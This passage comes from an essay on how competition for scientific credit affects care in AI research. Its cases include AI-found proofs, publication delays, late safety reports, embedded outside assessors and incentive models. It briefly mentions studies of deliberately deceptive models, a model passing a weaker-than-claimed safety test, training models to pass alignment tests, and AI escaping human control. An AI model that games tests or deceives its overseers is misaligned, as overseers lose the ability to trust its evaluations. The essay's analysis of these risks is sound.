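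The committee also drew criticism for keeping the proof from other scientists. On 25 November it released all the material it still had, marked as unassessed. Its members still think a short, fixed delay is valuable, but they want physicists to agree on the policy in an open discussion.

Anthropic faced a complaint much like Buckmaster's. In September it said that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that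 people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic had already told The New York Times that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them. The enzyme system's function was still unknown in early October, so the company announced the discovery before anyone could judge its importance. The early announcement isn't evidence that Anthropic skipped any safety check.

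Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the wider problem is whether researchers can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished discoveries. If they can't, some may keep their work away from the tools, much as Robert Boyle's contemporaries kept their results secret. Others may publish sooner than they want to, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did.

### The checks that survive a race

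On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, complained that companies often rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up, for isolating new methods or for citing earlier work. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The winners had discussed it for only about a week, and Tao regretted that they hadn't had time to consult more people.

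More than 7,000 people signed "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" within a week. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen argued that mathematicians have often had to work together to understand a proof too large for any one of them, and could do the same with proofs written by a machine.

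The medallists didn't complain that the proofs were wrong. In November, Alpöge announced a proof, found by working with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, he released it as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper. Researchers in a race have good reason to keep computer checking, which is fast and hard to dispute, but they put off explaining a proof and tracing the earlier work it draws on, because those tasks take human time.

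Safety work may divide in the same way, although this is only an analogy. A company can run thousands of automated tests overnight to see whether a model answers forbidden questions, but it has no equivalent of Lean to certify that a model lacks a hidden dangerous capability. As in the Yang–Mills committee's case, someone also needs time to notice when a model has passed a safety test that is slightly weaker than the claim its developer wants to make.

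### Credit without disclosure

Scientists have traditionally had to publish a finding to get credit for it. AI companies can partly avoid this. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof but not the model that found it, and it won admiration for both. Critics could check the proof line by line but could not examine the model, which is the part that might be dangerous. The argument that credit exposes developers to criticism is weaker when a company can get credit for what a model does while keeping the model private.

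Companies have also become more selective about what their researchers publish. Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The company delayed generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should come out. One former researcher called being unable to publish "a career killer". A person close to the company said the changes were meant to help researchers, who had been frustrated at spending time on papers the company would never approve. It still published hundreds of papers a year.

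That remark about careers shows how much credit still matters to individual researchers. But secrecy may change who stays. People who care most about publishing have the most reason to leave, and those who remain will tend to care more about pay, products or the work itself. A survey of a secretive company's staff might therefore find little interest in credit, partly because the people who wanted it most had left.

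Whether less publishing makes AI safer depends on what the company holds back. Withholding a method for training stronger models can keep it from reckless developers, but it also preserves the company's lead, and in Gan's model much of the racing comes from the hope of gaining a lead. Withholding details of an attack that has not yet been fixed protects users for a while. If a company withholds an unfavourable comparison with a competitor's model, that usually protects only the company.

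A DeepMind employee told Heikkilä and Morris that the company had stopped one paper that showed its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals, and another about vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. The person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities. A rule that holds back papers for their strategic value will reduce danger only when the commercially valuable papers are also the dangerous ones. Outside assessors can make up for some of the lost scrutiny if a company gives them access.

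*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on making AI safe that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways of training models on human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and nine were about testing for dangerous capabilities. One described models that researchers had made deceptive in order to study them, and none dealt with how to use a model safely if its developer doesn't trust it.

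This distribution is consistent with both commercial motives and the pursuit of credit. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more useful and less likely to embarrass its maker. Interpretability research suits academic papers, and publishing it gives attackers little help. But a low count may mean that a company did little research or that it kept the research private. Delaney and colleagues list reasons for keeping it private, including concerns about competitors, foreign governments and attackers, and the tedium of writing papers.

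Delaney and colleagues also thought that companies' incentives to study deliberately deceptive models were unlikely to grow much. But Anthropic has since published several studies of deceptive behaviour that attracted wide attention. That attention may have been part of the incentive. Staff may also simply have considered the work important, a possibility that Delaney and colleagues had set aside.

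### What researchers say about safety

Most AI researchers say they favour more safety work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers and found that a clear majority wanted institutions to review papers for possible harm before publication. Severin Field (2025) found that 78% of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek things like power and resources.

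These answers are of limited use here because none of the surveys measured whether people did less checking when they feared being scooped. It is easy to approve of safety research, and someone who sincerely wants the field to be more careful can still make an exception for their own paper when a deadline is close.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, was more candid about a conflict of this kind. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he continued his research if he expected governments to misuse it. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", as Raffi Khatchadourian reported in The New Yorker. Hinton mentioned only the pleasure of discovering something, not the wish to be recognized for it, though the remark is often taken as a confession of ambition. After leaving Google in 2023, he told The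 New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it.

Employees who have criticized their companies over safety usually blame the priority given to products. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had much more to do. Leike then joined Anthropic, a competitor, but nothing obliged him to criticize OpenAI publicly when he left.

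A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. They said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. If so, public accounts come disproportionately from former employees, who may be unhappier than the colleagues who stayed.

The most specific account is Cristina Criddle's April 2025 report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers days to examine its latest models, where they had once had several months. Her sources blamed competitive pressure to release models quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, partly through automated tests. That may be true of automated tests, but it is less reassuring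 about tests that depend on a person having time to explore.

### Models released before their safety reports

Companies usually publish a safety report with a major model, describing the tests they ran and what they found. In 2025 several reports came late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a brief first report about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that it considered the initial release experimental and had already done safety testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report, saying the model wasn't one of its most advanced. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report about six weeks later.

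Because the report was late, outsiders couldn't examine the test results while people were already using the model, and any criticism arrived too late to affect the release. The tests themselves may still have been done on time.

Safety staff get credit for these reports, so the desire for scientific credit would, if anything, have brought the reports out sooner. A missing report doesn't delay sales. The delays therefore look more like a result of commercial competition or understaffing than of a priority race between researchers.

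### Telling credit from money

Most cases don't help to separate the desire for credit from the desire for money. A case helps if being first brings credit but hardly any money, or if someone has to choose between the two.

| Case | Commercial value of acting quickly or keeping quiet | Who could gain credit | Likelier motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckmaster and Alpöge publish rough papers | Little, since neither employer backed the work | Both of them, by name | Credit |
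| OpenAI attacks Navier–Stokes | Publicity for a model not yet on sale | Mainly the company | Company prestige, with or without a commercial aim |
| OpenAI posts 722 manuscripts | Publicity | The company, since no person is listed as an author | Company prestige, with or without a commercial aim |
| DeepMind delays papers | A longer lead over competitors | Nobody, while the delay lasts | Market lead |
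| Companies publish safety reports late | An earlier launch | Nobody, until the report appears | Revenue or market lead |

DeepMind's rules are the best evidence about companies. The company gave up some credit, and its researchers gave up more, to protect a lead over competitors. One company's policy can't establish a general pattern, but it suggests that managers put competitive advantage ahead of credit when they can't have both. The best evidence about individuals comes from Buckmaster and Alpöge, who apparently abandoned a plan to take their time because they feared losing credit. But they also wanted to tell their side of the dispute, which gave them another reason to publish at once.

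Prize money didn't motivate OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. The prize was $1 million, and OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim it. Willison calculated that the tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) for all the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at the public prices for its GPT-6 Astra model. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, or about $6.5 million. OpenAI's true costs are unknown and probably lower.

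OpenAI also says it offered to recognize Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority when it believed they had solved the same problem. The offer makes more sense if OpenAI mainly wanted people to know what its model could do, which is the reason it gave, than if it wanted only to be first. It had shown a similar interest in speaking before a competitor when it announced GPT-2.

Many mathematicians think the underlying motive is commercial. According to The Next Web, their earlier statement about AI and mathematics, the Leiden Declaration, warned of a "strong commercial incentive" for technology companies to overstate what their products can do. A UC San Diego article about the declaration attributes premature claims of breakthroughs to constant pressure to outpace competitors. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, likewise describes companies choosing the best-known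 open problems to demonstrate their models. All of them infer the motive from the companies' situation. This is reasonable, but the companies would probably behave in much the same way if their staff were competing for prestige.

The Olympiad announcement is the hardest to classify. OpenAI wasn't yet selling the model, so announcing the result a few days earlier or later can't have affected sales, which points to credit as the motive. But in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interviewer from the firm recalled seeing an Olympiad gold medal on the slides when OpenAI pitched to it in 2021. Alex Wei, a researcher on the team, remembered Noam Brown asking in Wei's first week at the company when a model would win one. The researchers may have wanted the medal for its own sake and the executives may have wanted it to show investors, and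 the announcement served both groups.

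## Can credit be attached to care?

People who race for credit respond to what earns it, so institutions could try to give credit for care. Several have started. Some journals publish work by scientists who came second, AI conferences ask authors about possible harms, and in late 2026 two AI companies brought in outside assessors. Proposals for competitors in an AI race to reward or punish one another exist only in mathematical models. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these changes made AI researchers more careful.

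### Credit for coming second

In January 2018 the journal PLOS Biology announced that it would consider papers whose authors had just been beaten to a result. Its editors argued in *The importance of being second* (2018) that a result is more credible when two groups find it independently, and that this "organic" replication is better than a replication study done afterwards. A scooped team has six months from the first paper or preprint to submit its own, and the editors hoped it would use the time to strengthen the result. PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to its *Making strides in research reporting* (2021).

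The policy lets a team that hears of a rival finish its checks without fearing that these journals will reject its paper for not being first. PLOS Biology also requires the later paper to be at least as rigorous as the first, so the second team gets credit only if its work is careful. PLOS reported that the scooped studies its editors considered were thorough and of high quality. But the teams chose to submit them, and nobody knows how careful they would have been without the policy.

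Hill and Stein's measurements suggest that journals are a good place to intervene, since the losers of protein races lost citations mainly because they published in less prominent journals. But biologists overestimate how much a scooped team loses, so a journal policy can slow only researchers who know about it and believe it applies to them.

*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea in a simulation. The simulated scientists choose how much data to collect for each study. Larger samples give more reliable results but take longer, which gives competitors time to publish. New scientists tend to copy their most successful predecessors. When publishing first earned most of the reward, the population drifted towards small, unreliable studies. Giving runners-up more credit reduced the drift.

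Tiokhin's *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* explains that one well-meant reform, offering large rewards for negative results, encouraged small studies, because a small study often misses a real effect and the scientist could publish the miss. Testing for dangerous capabilities has the same problem. A team that searches briefly will usually find nothing, so it shouldn't get much credit for reporting that. NeurIPS (2026) now invites papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result, but tells authors to expect a high bar.

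Making each study take more effort to start helped in the simulation. A journal could do this by requiring scientists to register their plans in advance, which is a bigger burden for someone who runs many small studies than for someone who runs a few large ones. By the same reasoning, journals that publish faster may encourage hastier work. One reviewer thought the main results were inevitable given the model's assumptions. No reviewer checked the code, so the team hired somebody to do it.

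Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, studied the underlying problem with students at Arizona State University. Each student saw a grid of 25 covered tiles and had to guess whether more were yellow or blue. In the simpler version, they could uncover one tile a second. Some played alone. Others raced against an earlier player's recorded guesses and scored nothing on a grid if that player had already got it right. Students with a rival uncovered fewer tiles and guessed less accurately. Because this experiment included a group without rivals, which the AI race game described earlier lacked, it is better evidence that competition itself causes haste, at least in a simple game.

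Under the scoring rules, a player who guesses second against a rival who is right 80% of the time can expect a fifth of what the same guess would earn first. If runner-up credit let scooped players keep half their points, that would rise to three fifths. Tiokhin and Derex didn't test such a rule, so the evidence that runner-up credit reduces haste still comes from models, including the earlier worked example of the lone scientist.

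AI researchers have a shorter form of protection. NeurIPS says it generally won't reject a 2026 submission because of similar work that appeared online after 1 March, although authors must still cite and discuss that work. NeurIPS (2025) had a similar rule. Because the submission deadline usually falls in May, the rule covers only the last two or three months of a project. It protects a paper's chance of acceptance but doesn't secure public recognition for being first.

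Giving credit to runners-up could do harm if it extended to dangerous releases, because releasing a second copy of a withheld model mostly makes the model easier to get.

Physicists once tried to give credit for a discovery before publishing it. Shevlane recounts how Leo Szilard and colleagues at Columbia University, who feared a Nazi atomic bomb, agreed in 1939 to send papers on nuclear fission to the journal Physical Review. The journal would record when it received each paper and publish it later, and the dates might settle disputes over priority. The plan failed when a French team published the key result in Nature. AI researchers could set up a similar register for dangerous findings, but anyone who didn't join could undermine it in the same way.

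### What conferences ask authors

In 2020, after researchers objected to several papers at the previous year's conference, NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a "broader impact" statement discussing how their work might affect society. One of those papers described generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. Ethics reviewers also examined papers that other reviewers had flagged. The idea for the statements came from a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues to use peer review to make authors think about harm.

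Shevlane found that this leverage also made authors less candid. A researcher he calls Khal said authors wanted to "avoid anything that could possibly annoy the reviewers". They wrote about uncontroversial subjects such as climate change and unemployment, sometimes without having thought much about them. Others expected company lawyers and publicity staff to check industry researchers' statements.

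Researchers warned in a 2022 submission to another conference, ICLR, that AI with general, human-like abilities might escape human control. A reviewer complained that the statement lacked nuance and asked them to address the ethical implications of their own paper. The researchers deleted the warning and wrote that they couldn't foresee any negative social impact. The reviewer had a point, since one paper seldom brings such a danger much closer. But if every author reasons this way, nobody discusses a danger that hundreds of papers create together.

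The ethics reviewers' strongest sanction was rejection, which was too severe to use often. NeurIPS sent 13 papers for ethics review in 2020 and rejected four on ethical grounds. In 2021 it rejected one and accepted eight after their authors made changes. One of those eight described a way to identify people from how they play chess, which might also work on their writing. The authors added a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in a harmless setting first, and the conference accepted the paper with the method unchanged.

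The case of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, shows that the NeurIPS process was far from controlling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had delayed the paper because it worried about speeding up AI progress, but NeurIPS gave the paper a Best Paper award. Shevlane points out that a conference can't keep its community if it rejects most of its groundbreaking papers.

Shevlane made notes on the reviews of only 14 papers, so his examples show how the process can go wrong but can't establish how often it does. The organizers of the 2021 review said they wanted to educate authors rather than police them. In a 2020 survey, some researchers complained about the extra work, while others said the statement had made them think. Some of them may later have chosen safer projects, but Shevlane didn't try to measure this.

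In 2026 NeurIPS requires a checklist covering ethics and social impact, but not a separate impact statement. Authors should still consider possible harms, but any discussion in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit, whereas the 2020 statement came with extra space. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, although programme chairs can in extreme cases. The conference tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms. That addresses Khal's complaint in principle, but authors still have to trust reviewers to follow the instruction.

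Language technology conferences have made the answers public. Since EMNLP 2025, accepted papers have included the authors' completed checklist as an appendix, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). A misleading answer can lead to rejection without review. Publishing the answers lets colleagues spot false ones, which may encourage honesty about facts such as where the data came from. It could also make authors even more cautious about admitting what someone might do with their work.

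### Rewarding safe developers or punishing unsafe ones

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues asked whether competitors could discipline one another. In their model, two teams race over many rounds for a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions and advances one step per round, while an unsafe team skips them and advances s steps. With probability p, an unsafe team that wins or ties suffers a disaster and loses everything. Over time, teams copy strategies that earn more.

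Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast as two safe ones but lose their winnings to a disaster with probability p. Both would therefore do better in a safe race if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize. Over two races, one against a safe team and one against an unsafe team, a safe team wins a total of half a prize and an unsafe team wins one and a half, before allowing for speed and disasters. Safe behaviour therefore tends to spread only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between these thresholds, the teams would all do better if everyone were safe, yet unsafe teams take over.

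A safe team can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate. Or it can help a safe rival go faster by sharing knowledge or staff. Either way, the team loses some of its own speed. The table applies the model's formulas to unsafe teams that are 1.5 times as fast.

| What safe teams do | Risk of disaster above which they tend to displace unsafe teams |
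|---|---|
| Neither reward nor punish | 78% |
| Reward safe rivals, giving up as much speed as they provide | 78% |
| Reward safe rivals, giving up 1.5 steps to provide 3 | 44% |
| Punish unsafe rivals so severely that both teams stop | 33% |

Punishment can work even when it severely slows the team that punishes, because an unsafe team no longer gains anything by competing with a safe one. Rewards work only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. They reduce unsafe behaviour more than punishment does when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient much more. Even then the gain doesn't last, because teams that give rewards lose out to safe teams that accept them without giving any back, and those teams lose out to unsafe ones.

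The case for rewards is strongest when the danger is low or unknown. If p is below 33%, both teams would do better by taking the risk. Effective punishment can stop them from taking it, whereas rewards leave them free to go fast. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when it is clearly dangerous.

That advice depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. If a disaster would also hurt the public, a penalty that is excessive in the model might be worth having. Rewards also make development faster, which is a drawback if society needs time to prepare. In the third row of the table, two safe teams that reward each other advance 2.5 steps per round, compared with 1.5 for an unsafe team.

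Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment used the same speeds. Under the model, safe play should win out at a maximum risk of 90% but not at 60%, yet players chose Unsafe about as often in both groups. They may not have had time to learn which choice worked better, since habits in the model spread over many races. The players also couldn't reward or punish each other, so that part of the theory remains untested on people.

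Han and colleagues didn't model credit directly. In their model, public praise for a careful company would count as a reward only if it helped the company move faster, perhaps by attracting recruits or partners. Penalties require someone to notice that a team has skipped its checks, which competitors can rarely see.

### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors could find out how careful companies are, if companies gave them access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* states that the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported assessors' findings in its own safety reports "where possible and relevant", which left the company to decide what was relevant.

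METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all of them.

Later that year, two companies went beyond occasional tests. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope.

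| Arrangement | Who publishes | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report, early 2026 | METR | Decide which non-public information METR may disclose |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | METR | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| OpenAI and four groups, November 2026 | Each group | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

These terms let assessors earn credit for bad news. Assessors build prestige by publishing findings that turn out to be right, and alarming findings attract more attention than reassuring ones. A company's own safety staff may find the same problem but be unable to tell anyone. To this extent, the agreements support the view that credit can act as a safeguard, because they reward someone for finding fault.

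But assessors still need the company's cooperation. A group that embarrasses the company might not be invited back, and other companies might prefer a gentler assessor. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That should help it survive the loss of a partner, but it would still have little to report without access. Having four groups at OpenAI could help, because a company would find it harder to dismiss a problem that two of them had found separately, but it might also make each group easier to replace.

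A company's power to redact a report matters most when the evidence for a danger is confidential. The company could use confidentiality to protect the public or to hide an embarrassing result, and readers may be unable to tell which, as with DeepMind's publication rules. Delaying the report could matter just as much if it then appears after the company has released the model.

Assessors who want credit may also be tempted to exaggerate a minor finding, since a report with no findings may get little attention. Redactions would make the exaggeration harder for others to check. The agreements are too new for anyone to know which pressure is stronger. The best evidence will be whether a company renews a group's access after the first seriously damaging report.

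### Prestige for safety research

A more ambitious idea is to make safety research as prestigious as building better models. Prizes, conference places and good jobs in safety might attract talented people who now work on capabilities. Most AI researchers say they want society to give safety research a higher priority, so some may stay away because the work does less for their careers. Others may prefer different problems or better pay.

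The highest honours can currently go to the work that most worries safety researchers. Shevlane asked a safety researcher he calls Charlie whether the most dangerous papers will often be the ones with the most citations and awards, because those papers do the most to advance capabilities. "Yeah, roughly something like that," Charlie replied. GPT-3's award fits this description. Giving more prizes to safety work would change which achievements young researchers hope to match, even if conferences never rejected a paper for being dangerous.

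Conferences have begun to give more credit for checking published results. Since 2018, researchers have taken part in a challenge to reproduce machine-learning results, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the challenge would become an official part of the 2026 conference. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this as an experiment. The change lets people who check others' claims publish at a leading conference, which few could do before. Most of those claims, however, concern how well a method works rather than whether it is safe.

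People who want prestige may pursue whatever looks like safety to those who award it. The impact statements are a small example. Authors could satisfy reviewers by changing a paragraph, and many of the changes were of this kind. Prizes for safe models could similarly reward companies for training their models to pass alignment tests.

Registered reports can reward careful work before anyone knows the result. Reviewers judge the plan of a study, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the result, provided the scientists follow the plan. Tiokhin and Derex published their tile experiment this way, including an inconclusive result on whether competition makes people work harder. A journal could do the same for a search for a dangerous capability in an AI model, so testers would get credit for a thorough search that found nothing. The plan would have to be flexible, because some dangers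 emerge only when a tester follows up something unexpected. Reviewing the plan also takes time, and a company might release the model before the study began.

Safety research can also speed up the development it is supposed to make safer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop training on human feedback, which made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. If companies respond by speeding up, as they do in Gan's model, attracting good people to safety research would still reduce the danger, but by less than its supporters might hope.

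Prestige would probably bring priority races into safety research too. A team that rushes out a flawed safety method could do more harm than one that rushes out a slightly worse chatbot, because developers might rely on the method and drop other precautions. Judges could wait several years before awarding a prize, so others have time to try to break the method. That would reward work that lasts, but it wouldn't help a junior researcher who needs a publication to get a job next year.
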